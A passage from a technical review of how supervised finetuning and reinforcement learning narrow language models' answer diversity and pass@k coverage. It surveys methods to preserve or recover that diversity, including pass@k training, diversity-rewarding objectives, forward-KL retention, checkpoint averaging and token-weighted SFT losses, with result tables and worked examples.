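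Olmo 3 is better suited to checking for recovery because Karouzos and colleagues measured it after every training stage. The Instruct line starts from the Think model's SFT checkpoint, then goes through its own SFT, preference training and RL. Diversity is the average embedding distance between answers, excluding any separate reasoning trace. Pass@16 is given as a percentage. TruthfulQA questions are designed to elicit common misconceptions.

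| Checkpoint | Diversity, geometry | Pass@16, geometry | Pass@16, algebra | Pass@16, TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.198 | 50.3 | 75.6 | 28.5 |
| Think, after SFT | 0.107 | 59.5 | 78.8 | 21.5 |
| Think, after preference training | 0.114 | 61.6 | 78.2 | 13.8 |
| Think, after RL | 0.122 | 59.7 | 78.8 | 19.3 |
| Instruct, after SFT | 0.179 | 61.0 | 83.2 | 24.0 |
| Instruct, after preference training | 0.096 | 54.9 | 81.6 | 20.8 |
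| Instruct, after RL | 0.101 | 63.3 | 81.2 | 19.6 |

RL restored little of the diversity that earlier training had removed from Think, and it reduced Instruct's diversity further. Averaged over 15 tasks, RL raised Think's diversity by 4 points, mainly through gains on code and summarisation, while diversity on GSM8K and algebra hardly changed. In the Instruct line, SFT left diversity 38% below the base model's, preference training removed another 23 points, and RL removed 5 more. On GSM8K alone, RL removed a further 37% of the base model's diversity.

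The Think and Instruct lines used the same RL method without a KL penalty, so the method alone cannot explain why one gained and the other lost. Karouzos and colleagues think the results differed because of how much diversity each model had when RL began. Think had already lost most of its diversity, while Instruct still had some that RL could reduce.

A second round of SFT restored much more diversity. It turned the narrowed Think model into Instruct, using about 2.2 million examples from a wider range of sources, and recovered a median of 40% of the lost diversity across the 15 tasks. Recovery ranged from 89% on TruthfulQA to almost nothing on HumanEval, and two tasks lost even more diversity.

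Some of the recovered diversity probably consisted of mistakes, since the accuracy of the model's most likely answer on algebra fell from 76.4% to 56.2%. The new training also removed the reasoning traces, and on two of the three summarisation tasks, just switching off Think's reasoning after SFT raised diversity by more than retraining did. Karouzos and colleagues found, however, that this badly hurt the quality of Think's summaries. On mathematics, switching off reasoning had little effect on diversity, so most of the increase there must come from the new data or the further training, which the comparison does not separate.

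On mathematics, SFT did not lower pass@16, so there was no lost coverage to recover at that k. It cut Think's diversity on geometry almost in half but raised pass@16 by more than 9 points. The base model may have been at a disadvantage, because all models were sampled at a temperature of 0.6 and its developers recommend 1.0. Some of these problems also overlap with the finetuning data. Even so, these results show how a model can become much less varied and still solve more problems.

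In the Instruct line, preference training reduced coverage on geometry and RL restored it. Pass@16 fell from 61.0% after SFT to 54.9% after preference training, then rose to 63.3% after RL, which passes the coverage test with the SFT checkpoint as the reference. Diversity stayed at little more than half that checkpoint's level. The accuracy of the model's most likely answer rose from 23.0% to 42.6% during RL, which probably accounts for much of the recovered coverage. The average pass@16 also doesn't show whether the model regained the problems it had lost or solved different ones.

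TruthfulQA is the closest match to the situation Dang and colleagues describe, because SFT did lower coverage there. Think's pass@16 fell from the base model's 28.5% to 21.5% after SFT and 13.8% after preference training. RL raised it to 19.3%, still below its level after SFT. In the Instruct line, RL lowered pass@16 further.

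## Reinforcement learning that rewards variety

Ordinary RL gives every correct answer to a problem the same reward, so its objective does not favor a rare correct answer over a common one. Several research groups have changed the objective to favor rare correct answers, and most report a higher pass@k than with ordinary RL.

That comparison cannot show that lost diversity has come back. A modified method can leave a model more diverse than ordinary RL does but still less diverse than the checkpoint where RL started, in which case it has only slowed the loss. Even a method that increases diversity beyond that checkpoint's may not recover all that SFT removed. Each result therefore also needs to be compared with the checkpoint where RL started and with one from before SFT.

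### Rewarding a set of samples for one success

Pass@k training treats k samples as a single attempt that succeeds if any of them is right. If k = 4 and each sample is right with probability p, the objective is 1 − (1 − p)^4, and its derivative with respect to p is 4(1 − p)^3. By the chain rule, the update is the one ordinary RL would make on the same problem, multiplied by this derivative.

Suppose right answers share one adjustable score and wrong answers share another, as in the earlier softmax example. Raising the right answers' score then increases p at the rate p(1 − p), which gives the last two columns below.

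| Success rate (p) | Multiplier, 4(1 − p)³ | Ordinary RL, p(1 − p) | Pass@4 training, 4p(1 − p)⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.004 | 0.090 | 0.0004 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.250 | 0.125 |
| 0.2 | 2.05 | 0.160 | 0.328 |
| 0.01 | 3.88 | 0.010 | 0.038 |
| 0 | 4.00 | 0 | 0 |

Ordinary RL gives about nine times as much weight to a problem with a 90% success rate as to one with a 1% success rate, whereas pass@4 training gives about a hundred times as much weight to the 1% problem as to the 90% problem.

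The multiplier is largest at p = 0, when no answer in the group is right, but the update it multiplies is then zero, so the model still learns nothing from that group.

The multiplier is also the same for every correct answer to a problem. In the earlier example, where the model solved a problem by algebra 80% of the time and by geometry 5% of the time, algebra would still gain more than geometry. But the total success rate was 90%, so the update would be only 0.4% as large as under ordinary RL. Pass@4 training would therefore slow the loss of variety on that problem without reversing it.

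Chen, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Pass@k Training for Adaptively Balancing Exploration and Exploitation of Large Reasoning Models*, turned this objective into a variant of GRPO. They draw N samples, consider every possible set of k among them, and give each set a reward of 1 if it contains a right answer. If c samples are right, the average reward of the sets is

R̄ = 1 − C(N − c, k) / C(N, k),

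which is the usual pass@k estimate. Each right sample gets an advantage of (1 − R̄) / √(R̄(1 − R̄)), and the wrong samples share an equal and opposite total. The table compares the result with GRPO for eight samples and k = 4.

| Right answers in group | GRPO: right / wrong | Pass@4 training: right / wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 / −0.38 | +1.00 / −0.14 |
| 2 | +1.73 / −0.58 | +0.52 / −0.17 |
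| 4 | +1.00 / −1.00 | +0.12 / −0.12 |
| 7 | +0.38 / −2.65 | 0 / 0 |

The only right answer in a group gets 2.65 times the advantage of a right answer in a half-right group under GRPO, and about 8 times under pass@4 training. Pass@4 training also makes all the advantages smaller, which slows learning, but Chen, Qin and colleagues found that a higher learning rate made up for this. With 32 samples and k = 4, their formula gives the most total weight to problems that the model solves 25% of the time, while GRPO gives the most to problems it solves 50% of the time.

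They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on logic puzzles and tested it on those and other tasks. Each cell below gives pass@1 followed by pass@k. They do not state the value of k in their results tables.

| Test | Before RL | Ordinary RL | Pass@k training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enigmata (puzzles) | 4.8 / 10.1 | 12.9 / 21.3 | 17.9 / 29.8 |
| ARC-AGI-1 (visual patterns) | 2.4 / 4.8 | 3.3 / 3.8 | 4.0 / 5.3 |
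| KORBench (unfamiliar rules) | 36.5 / 45.9 | 37.7 / 45.6 | 47.7 / 63.5 |
| AIME 2025 | 4.2 / 15.8 | 5.4 / 19.1 | 7.1 / 22.4 |

Pass@k finished above the starting checkpoint on all four tests, so training raised it rather than just slowing its decline. But the model could hardly solve the Enigmata puzzles at first, and ordinary RL also doubled its pass@k there, so much of the gain must be new learning. For the 32-billion-parameter version, the two methods were close on Enigmata, at 45.2 / 56.0 for ordinary RL and 44.5 / 57.4 for pass@k training.

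A round of ordinary RL after pass@k training raised the 7B model's Enigmata scores further, to 30.8 / 40.6. This suggests that pass@k training can prepare a model for ordinary RL by providing more correct answers to reinforce.

Pass@k training can also hurt pass@1. *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training* (2026) proves that when the gradients of the two objectives conflict, a small enough step that raises pass@k will lower pass@1. Suppose an update raises the success rate on a hard problem from 0.10 to 0.11 but lowers it on an easy one from 0.90 to 0.88. Average pass@4 rises from 0.672 to 0.686, while average pass@1 falls from 0.500 to 0.495. Chen, Qin and colleagues saw a similar trade-off when they trained Seed1.5-VL-Small, a model that handles images. Its pass@k on MathVision, a set of math problems with pictures, rose from 72.5 to 75.6, but its pass@1 fell from 54.6 to 53.9.

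Pass@k rewards are also difficult to use with small groups of samples. Gai and colleagues tried them on Countdown, a puzzle where the model combines three or four numbers to reach a target. They used five samples per problem, and training collapsed for every k from 2 to 4. At k = 4, the formula above gives a signal only when exactly one of the five samples is right, so most groups may have provided no signal.

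### Rewarding success and difference together

Pass@k training spreads a model's attempts only indirectly. Hamid, Orney and colleagues (2026), in *Polychromic Objectives for Reinforcement Learning*, put variety into the reward itself. They score a set of n attempts by

f = (average reward of the set) × d,

where d is the share of distinct attempts in the set, or zero if all the attempts are alike. Every attempt in the set then receives the same update.

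A set of four correct algebra solutions to one problem scores zero. Replacing one with a correct geometry solution raises both d and the score to 0.5. But a set with two correct algebra solutions, one correct geometry solution and one wrong attempt by a third method scores 0.75 × 0.75, or 0.56. A set with a mistake can therefore score higher than a set without one. Hamid and colleagues intend this, since an unsuccessful attempt may lead to a useful strategy later, but it can reduce accuracy.

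They added the objective to PPO and tested it in BabyAI and Minigrid, where an agent follows instructions in a grid of rooms. Two attempts counted as distinct if the agent visited different sets of rooms. They first trained the policies on expert demonstrations, then trained them with RL and tested them on the same 50 combinations of layout and task. The table gives single-attempt success rates as percentages.

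| Task | Before RL | REINFORCE | PPO | Polychromic PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goto | 34.2 | 73.0 | 46.2 | 80.2 |
| Pickup | 21.4 | 39.8 | 33.4 | 63.2 |
| Synthseq | 20.2 | 45.4 | 32.2 | 47.0 |
| Bosslevel | 20.6 | 33.4 | 38.8 | 45.2 |
| Four Rooms | 70.4 | 89.6 | 89.2 | 92.4 |

Hamid and colleagues measured pass@k up to k = 160 on the four BabyAI tasks other than Four Rooms. REINFORCE and PPO fell below the starting policy at large k, while polychromic PPO matched or beat it at almost every k. By the coverage test, polychromic PPO avoided losing coverage relative to the starting policy and often increased it.

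Algorithmic Creativity comes closer to testing variety. In this task, the model must list triangles in a graph that it knows only from training. PPO raised the validity score from 57 to 84 but cut the number of different valid triangles from 57 to 48. Polychromic PPO raised both by about a third, validity to 77 and the number of different valid triangles to 76, so the policy seems to have kept its original variety while making fewer mistakes.

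Applying this to language models would take some work. The algorithm has to restart from the middle of an attempt many times, which takes a lot of compute when answers are long. It also needs a way to measure how different two attempts are, and for mathematical proofs there is no test as simple as checking whether they visited different rooms.

### Bonuses for rarely seen answers

On problems with a checkable result, the final answer provides a cheap measure of difference. Song, Kempe and Munos (2025), in *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning*, found that models gave fewer than 50 different final answers per training problem on average, even over a large number of samples. That is few enough to count. They add to each sample's advantage a bonus proportional to

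min(1, 1/√N(x, a)) − b₀,

where N(x, a) is how many times answer a has come up for problem x during training and b₀ is a constant. With b₀ = 0.5, an answer that has come up once gets +0.5 and one that has come up a hundred times gets −0.4. The update leaves out the tokens of the final answer, so the model cannot earn the bonus just by writing a different number at the end.

Unlike pass@k training, this bonus provides a learning signal when all the samples in a group are wrong. GRPO's advantages are then all zero, but the bonus still pushes the model away from its usual wrong answers and towards ones it has rarely tried. It can therefore help a model find a right answer outside its effective support. It does not encourage variety among correct solutions to a problem with one right answer, because an algebraic solution and a geometric one end in the same number and share one count.

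A second version penalises each answer by the share of other samples in the current group that repeat it. This directly discourages repetition within a group, whereas under the count-based bonus the model may still repeat one answer throughout a group and change it only over time.

Song and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and the Qwen-2.5-7B base model on mathematics, then measured pass@k on MATH-500, AIME and AMC problems for k from 1 to 32. The count-based bonus without the constant b₀ helped the models solve more training problems but did not consistently improve test scores. The bonus with b₀ gave better pass@k than GRPO at nearly every k. By the end of training, the repetition penalty usually gave the best pass@k at large k.

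These comparisons are with GRPO, so they show that the methods do less damage than ordinary RL, but not that they improve on the starting model. GRPO was a weak baseline in one case because the Llama model's test scores were lower at the end of its GRPO run than at an early checkpoint.

Counts of different answers in groups of eight show where the variety came from.

| Method | Problems solved during training | Problems not yet solved |
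|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 2.28 | 4.81 |
| Count-based bonus | 2.27 | 4.86 |
| Repetition penalty | 2.28 | 5.39 |

The repetition penalty added variety only on problems where all the answers so far had been wrong. More varied guesses may eventually include the right one, but that is different from having more ways to solve the same problem.

### Penalising the loss of old answers

*The Choice of Divergence* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) argues that the usual KL penalty measures the distance from the starting checkpoint in the wrong direction. The usual penalty averages log[π(y) / π₀(y)] over answers from the new model π, while the forward KL averages log[π₀(y) / π(y)] over answers from the starting checkpoint π₀.

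Suppose the old model used algebra with probability 0.95 and geometry with probability 0.05, and the new model shifts towards algebra.

| New probability of geometry | Usual penalty | Forward KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.001 | 0.046 | 0.148 |
| 0.000001 | 0.051 | 0.492 |

The usual penalty can never exceed 0.051 in this example, even if geometry disappears, whereas the forward penalty grows without limit. This is why *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (2025) describes the forward KL as covering all of a distribution's modes and the usual KL as seeking only some of them. However, the paper notes that the forward KL can also keep probability on poor answers.

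The difference at the exact optimum is smaller than these labels suggest. Maximising average reward minus η times the forward KL gives

π*(y) = η π₀(y) / (λ − r(y)),

where λ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Two answers with the same reward therefore keep their original ratio, just as they do under the usual penalty. The practical advantage comes from sampling. If the new model has almost stopped using geometry, its own samples seldom reveal the loss, but the old model's samples still contain geometry 5% of the time.

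Li and colleagues' method, DPH-RL, draws eight answers per training problem from the starting model. Problems that the starting model solves nearly every time go into a retention set, and the new model is trained to keep giving the stored correct answers. With the forward KL, this amounts to SFT on the starting model's own correct answers. Another version uses the Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence, which also compares the two models on the stored answers but is bounded. All other problems get ordinary RL with no penalty. The method therefore doesn't directly protect a rare correct answer to a hard problem, which can benefit only if what the model retains on easy problems carries over to hard ones.

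Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was trained to write SQL database queries on the Bird benchmark and also tested on Spider, a similar benchmark it had not trained on. Greedy accuracy is used as a proxy for pass@1.

| Method | Bird, greedy | Bird, pass@8 | Bird, pass@16 | Spider, pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 42.4 | 68.8 | 75.0 | 93.2 |
| GRPO | 58.5 | 66.2 | 67.7 | 80.6 |
| Usual KL penalty | 60.0 | 69.8 | 71.8 | 80.6 |
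| DPH-RL, forward KL | 60.4 | 70.1 | 71.6 | 85.7 |
| DPH-RL, JS | 62.8 | 70.5 | 72.4 | 84.1 |
| DPH-RL, JS, all problems | 57.4 | 73.1 | 76.6 | 90.3 |

On Bird, both main versions of DPH-RL finished above the starting model on pass@8 but below it on pass@16, and the usual KL penalty did almost as well. On Spider, DPH-RL clearly beat the usual penalty, but its pass@16 still fell at least 7 points below the starting model's.

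In the last row, Li and colleagues applied both the reward and the retention penalty to all training problems. This version did better on Bird, with pass@16 ending 1.6 points above the starting model, but its greedy accuracy was lower than under GRPO. They rejected it because the model could satisfy both terms by copying the one stored answer to each problem.

The mathematics results depended on the model. Averaged over seven benchmarks at k from 8 to 64, GRPO raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's coverage from 65.4% to 67.7%, and the JS version of DPH-RL raised it to 70.7%. Llama's coverage fell from 55.1% to 51.8% with GRPO and to 54.2% with the JS version. DPH-RL was most useful for skills outside the training task. When Llama was trained only on SQL, its mathematics score fell from 60.4% to 52.4% with GRPO but rose to 61.0% with the forward-KL version.

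### Giving improbable correct answers more reward

Unlike either KL penalty, a reward that depends on an answer's current probability can change the relative probabilities of correct answers. The simplest version is an entropy bonus, which rewards the model for spreading its probability more evenly. But this makes improbable mistakes more likely along with improbable solutions.

Gai and colleagues found that the bonus helped on some tasks and hurt on others. It lowered pass@8 by 9.0 points on logic puzzles, which had about 1.5 solution methods each, and by 6.0 points on mathematics problems, which had 3.7. It raised pass@8 by 3.4 points on Countdown, where problems had 15.7. These results only suggest that the bonus works better when problems have more solution methods, because GPT-5 estimated the number of methods and the models differed between tasks. Chen, Qin and colleagues found that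 a larger bonus destabilised training, while smaller ones did worse than pass@k training.

Gai and colleagues' own method, Differential Smoothing, limits the bonus to correct answers. In its simplest form, the reward for a correct answer y is

r(y) − γ log π₀(y),

where γ sets the size of the bonus and π₀(y) is the answer's probability under the reference model. The reward for wrong answers does not change. With a KL penalty of strength β, the optimum gives each correct answer a weight of π₀(y)^(1 − γ/β) exp(1/β), which shrinks the differences between them.

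In the earlier example with β = 0.2, ordinary RL kept algebra 16 times as likely as geometry. Setting γ = 0.1 changes the optimum as follows.

| Answer | Before RL | Ordinary RL | Differential Smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra | 0.80 | 0.888 | 0.666 |
| Geometry | 0.05 | 0.056 | 0.167 |
| Checking cases | 0.05 | 0.056 | 0.167 |
| Wrong answer | 0.10 | 0.001 | 0.001 |

Algebra is now only four times as likely as geometry, and with γ = β all three methods would be equally likely. In principle, the bonus could restore the variety that SFT removed, without using any earlier checkpoint. But it would work only for answers that the model samples during training, since a method that never appears gets no bonus. The bonus also doesn't distinguish unusual methods from unusual wording, so an oddly phrased algebra solution may get as large a bonus as a geometry solution if it is equally improbable.

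The full algorithm, DS-GRPO, adds −γ_p log π(y) to the advantage of each correct sample and +γ_n log π(y) to that of each wrong one, where π(y) is the current model's probability of the sample. The second term penalizes improbable mistakes most, and Gai and colleagues found that this improves accuracy. On five mathematics benchmarks, with Qwen and Ministral models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, DS-GRPO beat GRPO by 0.2 to 2.9 points at pass@1 and by 0.5 to 6.7 points at pass@64. On Countdown, with Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, it was about 4% better than GRPO at every k.

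They also compared both methods with the starting model at much larger k than the other studies used. The figures are changes in percentage points.

| Samples (k) | GRPO | DS-GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +9.5 | +12.7 |
| 64 | +8.8 | +8.3 |
| 1,024 | +5.1 | +6.8 |
| 3,072 | −1.4 | +2.7 |
| 8,192 | −3.8 | +1.6 |

DS-GRPO stayed above the starting model throughout, which is the best evidence here that changing the reward can prevent the loss of coverage at large k. However, this is a single comparison, and Gai and colleagues do not say which model or test problems it covers. At 8,192 samples, lucky guesses could also strongly affect the results.

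### Whether SFT had already narrowed the starting models

None of these five papers tests whether SFT had reduced the diversity of its starting checkpoint, so their diversity gains over that checkpoint are not evidence that RL restored what SFT removed.

Several of the starting models had already been finetuned. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct are chat models, and Hamid and colleagues' policies had learned by imitating experts, which is close to SFT. But the researchers did not compare these models with their earlier checkpoints, so a gain in pass@k could come from new learning, recovery of lost diversity, or both. The Qwen base models had not gone through a separate SFT stage in these experiments, so their results cannot show whether reinforcement learning restores diversity that finetuning removed.

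A direct test would be to train with GRPO and each modified method, starting from Liu and colleagues' over-trained EvoLM checkpoint, and see whether any of them brings pass@k back to the level of the 2-epoch checkpoint. This would take fairly little compute. Counting the distinct approaches among the correct solutions would also measure variety.

Judging by the formulas, Pass@k training and Differential Smoothing would give extra weight to a rare right answer when the model samples it, but would do little to help the model find one in the first place. The bonus for rarely seen answers would push the model to try other answers even when every sample is wrong, but wouldn't guide it towards the right one.

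DPH-RL has a different limitation, which might be easier to remove. Li and colleagues take the stored answers from the checkpoint where RL starts, so after heavy SFT the model would rehearse answers that already lack variety. Taking them from the base model or an early SFT checkpoint would give the model examples of solutions it had lost.

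## Recovering diversity from earlier weights, and finetuning that loses less

A model's earlier checkpoints may still have the diversity that SFT removes. Dang and colleagues found that averaging the parameters of an early and a late SFT checkpoint restored almost all of the lost pass@k and also improved pass@1. They adapted the method from WiSE-FT, which Wortsman and colleagues introduced in *Robust Fine-Tuning of Zero-Shot Models* (2022) to improve finetuned models' performance on unfamiliar data.

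### Averaging an early and a late checkpoint

Let w₀ be the parameters of the early checkpoint and w_t those of the late one. The new model's parameters are

w = δ w₀ + (1 − δ) w_t,

where δ is between 0 and 1. The original WiSE-FT used the pretrained model as w₀. Dang and colleagues used the checkpoint from the end of the first SFT epoch and usually set δ to 1/2, so each parameter is the mean of its two earlier values. The result is a single model of the same size, which costs no more to run.

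On GSM8K, the researchers averaged the weights of each later SFT checkpoint of Gemma-2-2B with those of the first-epoch checkpoint, and the averaged model's pass@1 and pass@k both rose throughout SFT. For a range of δ values, the averaged model had a higher pass@1 than the last SFT checkpoint and a higher pass@k than the early one, so it passes the coverage test with the early checkpoint as the reference. The comparison does not include the base model, so we can't tell whether the first epoch of SFT had already reduced coverage.

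Pass@k assumes a perfect checker, so Dang and colleagues also tested two imperfect ways of picking one answer from many samples, majority vote and a reward model (a separate network that scores solutions). On 500 MATH problems, the averaged Gemma model did 5–7% better than the last SFT checkpoint, and its lead grew with the number of samples.

They also averaged two checkpoints from the OpenThoughts run described earlier, in which pass@k growth had slowed but pass@k had not fallen. Averaging the final checkpoint with the one from epoch 3 improved both pass@1 and pass@k on AIME 2024. Since that run had not lost coverage, this was a gain rather than a recovery. The test was small, with 30 problems and 40 samples for each.

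The averaged model was also the best starting point in the GRPO comparison described earlier. It reached a higher pass@1 with less training data than either the early or the final SFT checkpoint. Dang and colleagues report only pass@1 for these runs, so their results do not show how much of the restored coverage remained after RL.

A simplified example shows how averaging can improve both measures. Suppose each answer's raw score changes in a straight line as the parameters move from one checkpoint to the other. Averaging the parameters then averages the scores, and each answer's new probability is proportional to

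√(p_early × p_late).

In a hypothetical example, two problems each have one right answer and eleven wrong ones. On both problems, the early model gives the right answer a probability of 0.45 and each wrong answer 0.05. The late model gives its most likely answer 0.97, its second most likely 0.02 and each of the other ten 0.001. Its most likely answer is right on the first problem, but on the second the right answer is its second most likely.

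| Model | Right on problem 1 | Right on problem 2 | Pass@1 | Pass@32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 1.00 |
| Late | 0.97 | 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.74 |
| Averaged | 0.87 | 0.25 | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Late, temperature 2 | 0.68 | 0.10 | 0.39 | 0.98 |

The averaged model does well because an answer keeps a high probability only if both checkpoints assign it enough probability. The early model assigns little to the late model's confident mistake, and the late model assigns almost none to the early model's scattered guesses. Averaging would not help if both checkpoints assigned a high probability to the same wrong answer. Real networks also respond to parameter changes in more complicated ways, so averaging two arbitrary checkpoints could produce a model worse than either.

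Averaging adds no data or training signal, so the diversity it restores comes from the earlier weights. Someone who has only the final checkpoint cannot use this method.

### Why raising the temperature is a weaker repair

In the last row of the table, the late model samples at a temperature of 2. This halves every raw score, which has the same effect as averaging the late model's scores with those of a model that scores all answers equally. Weight averaging uses an early checkpoint in place of that uniform model. Raising the temperature therefore spreads probability over good and bad alternatives alike, while the early checkpoint's scores help distinguish between them.

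Dang and colleagues observed this difference on GSM8K. They sampled Gemma's SFT checkpoints at temperatures from 0.7 to 1.6, and none reached the pass@k of the final averaged model. Unlike a higher temperature, weight averaging reduced both the average error rate and its variation between problems.

They also tried methods that remove unlikely tokens before each draw, which should make a high temperature safer. Top-k sampling keeps a fixed number of the most likely tokens, and min-p sampling drops tokens whose probability is below a set fraction of the most likely token's. They tuned the temperature and cutoff for each method. The table compares the results with the best possible choice of k answers, which is to submit the k final answers that the model gives most often.

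| Method | Pass@4, best checkpoint | Pass@8, best checkpoint | Pass@4, last checkpoint | Pass@8, last checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature only | 0.67 | 0.76 | 0.65 | 0.74 |
| Top-p | 0.67 | 0.76 | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| Min-p | 0.67 | 0.76 | 0.66 | 0.74 |
| Top-k | 0.67 | 0.76 | 0.65 | 0.74 |
| Best possible choice | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.88 |

The paper attributes the best-checkpoint figures to Gemma in one place and to Qwen-2.5-0.5B in another. Whichever is correct, the sampling method made almost no difference at the best checkpoint, and every method scored about 16 points below the best possible pass@4. The best possible pass@4 at the last checkpoint was still 0.81, so the right answers usually still ranked high at the end of SFT.

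The best possible choice is an upper bound, not a practical method, because finding a model's most common answers takes many samples, and anyone who has drawn those samples could check them all.

With tuned sampling, the last checkpoint's pass@8 was only about 2 points below the best checkpoint's. Adjusting the temperature may therefore hide much of SFT's damage at small k. These figures don't show whether this holds at hundreds of samples, where rarer answers matter more.

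### Averaging with the base model and resetting neurons

Liu and colleagues applied a related repair, Rejuvenation, to the EvoLM-4B model that 32 epochs of SFT had made overconfident and hard to improve with RL. The five-step procedure averages the model with its base model and then resets the neurons that contribute most to the overconfidence.

1. Average every parameter of the over-trained model with the corresponding parameter of the base model, giving each a weight of 0.5.
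2. Run the base model and the over-trained model on a set of example solutions, and measure how uncertain each is about the next token at every position. Select the positions where the two differ most. These are mainly logical connectives.
3. At each selected position, estimate how much each neuron in the over-trained model raises the score of the example's token.
4. Take the 1% of neurons with the largest positive contributions at each position, and combine these into one set.
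5. In the averaged model, return the weights of those neurons to their base-model values.

For neurons that write directly to the model's running internal state, the estimate in step 3 is

s = a ⟨W, d⟩,

where a is the neuron's activation, W is its vector of output weights and d is the direction in the internal state that raises the chosen token's score. A neuron gets a high score if it is strongly active and pushes in that direction. For the other neurons, the method multiplies the activation by the gradient of the token's score. Both are approximations, because later layers can cancel what an earlier neuron adds.

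The table gives pass@1 after GRPO from each starting checkpoint. Liu and colleagues average the five mathematics benchmarks and the three unfamiliar multiple-choice tests separately, and the overall score is the mean of those two averages, so both groups count equally.

| Checkpoint before RL | Mathematics | Unfamiliar tests | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 epochs, no repair | 17.5 | 12.2 | 14.9 |
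| 32 epochs, averaging only | 19.3 | 14.8 | 17.0 |
| 32 epochs, averaging and reset | 19.7 | 15.3 | 17.5 |
| 2 epochs, no repair | 20.0 | 14.1 | 17.0 |

Averaging alone provided 2.1 of the 2.6 points of improvement. The overall score varied only between 16.6 and 17.0 as the over-trained model's averaging weight ranged from 0.4 to 0.55.

The evidence for resetting neurons is weaker. Resetting 1% and 2% per position gave scores of 17.5 and 17.3, but resetting 0.5% and 4% gave 16.7 and 15.6, both worse than averaging alone. The researchers compared these settings on the same benchmarks they used for their main results, so the half-point gain could partly come from picking the best of four settings.

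Rejuvenation also helped Qwen3-8B on the retail tasks of τ-bench, raising its success rate after RL from 70.3% to 77.0%, slightly below the moderately finetuned model's 78.3%. On the airline tasks, rejuvenation lowered the rate from 19.9% to 17.5%.

These results are for final accuracy, and Liu and colleagues do not report pass@k after the repair. On MATH-500, the repaired model reached a pass@1 of 26.2% after RL, so its pass@k would need to be only 4.3 points higher to match the 2-epoch checkpoint's coverage. The unrepaired model's pass@k would need to be 8.5 points above its own pass@1. The repaired model is therefore more likely to have regained the lost coverage.

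As the earlier checkpoint, the base model has lost no diversity to SFT, but it also lacks what SFT taught. An early SFT checkpoint has learned the task and the answer format, which may be why Dang and colleagues' averaged model was accurate immediately, while Rejuvenation reduced accuracy until RL raised it again.

### Losses that treat example tokens differently

A different approach is to change the SFT loss so that less diversity disappears in the first place. One such method is GEM, from *Preserving Diversity in Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2025), which Dang and colleagues describe as a game-theoretic method that encourages sparse updates. Other methods give each token in an example its own weight m_t, so that the loss becomes

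−Σ m_t log p_t,

where p_t is the model's probability of the example's token at position t. Ordinary SFT sets every weight to 1.

DFT, a widely used version, sets m_t to the model's current probability of the token. This reduces the influence of tokens that the model finds surprising, but it also creates a feedback loop. Let f_i be the share of examples that continue with token i at some position. The average DFT update to that token's score is proportional to

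p_i (f_i − f̄),

where f̄ is the average of f over the model's own probabilities. This has the same form as the average REINFORCE update, with the token's frequency in the examples in place of the reward. DFT should therefore favor tokens that are already common, as RL does.

*PriFT* (Wang, Salzmann and colleagues, 2026) avoids this loop by computing the token weights with a frozen copy of the pre-SFT model. In PriFT-prob, m_t is the frozen model's probability of the token. Suppose 60% of examples continue with algebra and 40% with geometry, and the frozen model gave them probabilities of 0.5 and 0.3. The optimum for ordinary SFT is 0.60 and 0.40, while DFT moves towards algebra alone. The optimum for PriFT-prob is 0.71 and 0.29, which keeps both methods but favors algebra, which the frozen model already gave a higher probability.

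The second version, PriFT-mass, either keeps a token in the loss or drops it. It adds up the frozen model's probabilities for all tokens no more likely than the example's token, and keeps the token if the total is at least 0.5. If three possible tokens have probabilities of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, their totals are 1.00, 0.60 and 0.25, so it drops only the third. This prevents easy tokens, such as function words, from dominating the loss just because the model was nearly certain of them.

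Changing the weights does not help much when the data contain only one solution to a problem, because the loss still pushes the model towards that solution.

Wang and colleagues finetuned Qwen3-8B-Base for one epoch on 100,000 math solutions, then trained several of the resulting checkpoints with DAPO, a variant of GRPO. Each cell gives pass@1 followed by pass@16, averaged over five benchmarks.

| SFT method | Before RL | After RL |
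|---|---|---|
| No SFT | 29.9 / 66.4 | – |
| Ordinary SFT | 23.2 / 55.0 | 42.7 / 70.2 |
| DFT | 36.4 / 57.4 | 39.6 / 59.4 |
| PriFT-prob | 36.7 / 63.8 | 46.2 / 70.2 |
| PriFT-mass | 39.2 / 65.6 | 47.7 / 67.6 |

Unlike the mathematics experiments covered earlier, these results include the model before SFT. Ordinary SFT lowered its pass@16 by 11.4 points, and RL then raised it by 15.2, to 3.8 points above its original score. The result passes the coverage test with the pre-SFT model as the reference, and is the clearest counterexample so far to the broad claim that coverage "fails to recover with reinforcement learning".

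The counterexample has limits. SFT had also lowered pass@1, so it had made the model worse in general as well as narrower, and RL may have mostly repaired the general decline. A k of 16 is small, and the average doesn't show whether the model could again solve the same problems that SFT had made it fail. The researchers also tested every model with a chat-style prompt, which may have understated what the base model could do.

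The DFT checkpoint is closer to the narrowing that Dang and colleagues describe, with a higher pass@1 than the original model and a lower pass@16. RL added only 2.0 points to its pass@16, which stayed 7 points below the original model's. RL therefore recovered coverage from one finetuned checkpoint but not from another, even though both came from the same base model and had the same RL settings. Liu and colleagues also found DFT disappointing as preparation for RL. Their EvoLM model reached an overall score of 15.2 after 32 epochs of DFT followed by RL, barely above the 14.9 from ordinary SFT.

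Both PriFT versions preserved much more coverage during SFT than ordinary SFT did, but after RL neither had a higher pass@16 on this model. Their pass@1 was higher, by 3.6 and 5.0 points. On the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, PriFT-mass scored higher than ordinary SFT on both measures after RL, with a pass@1 of 39.0 compared with 32.2 and a pass@16 of 67.2 compared with 61.6.

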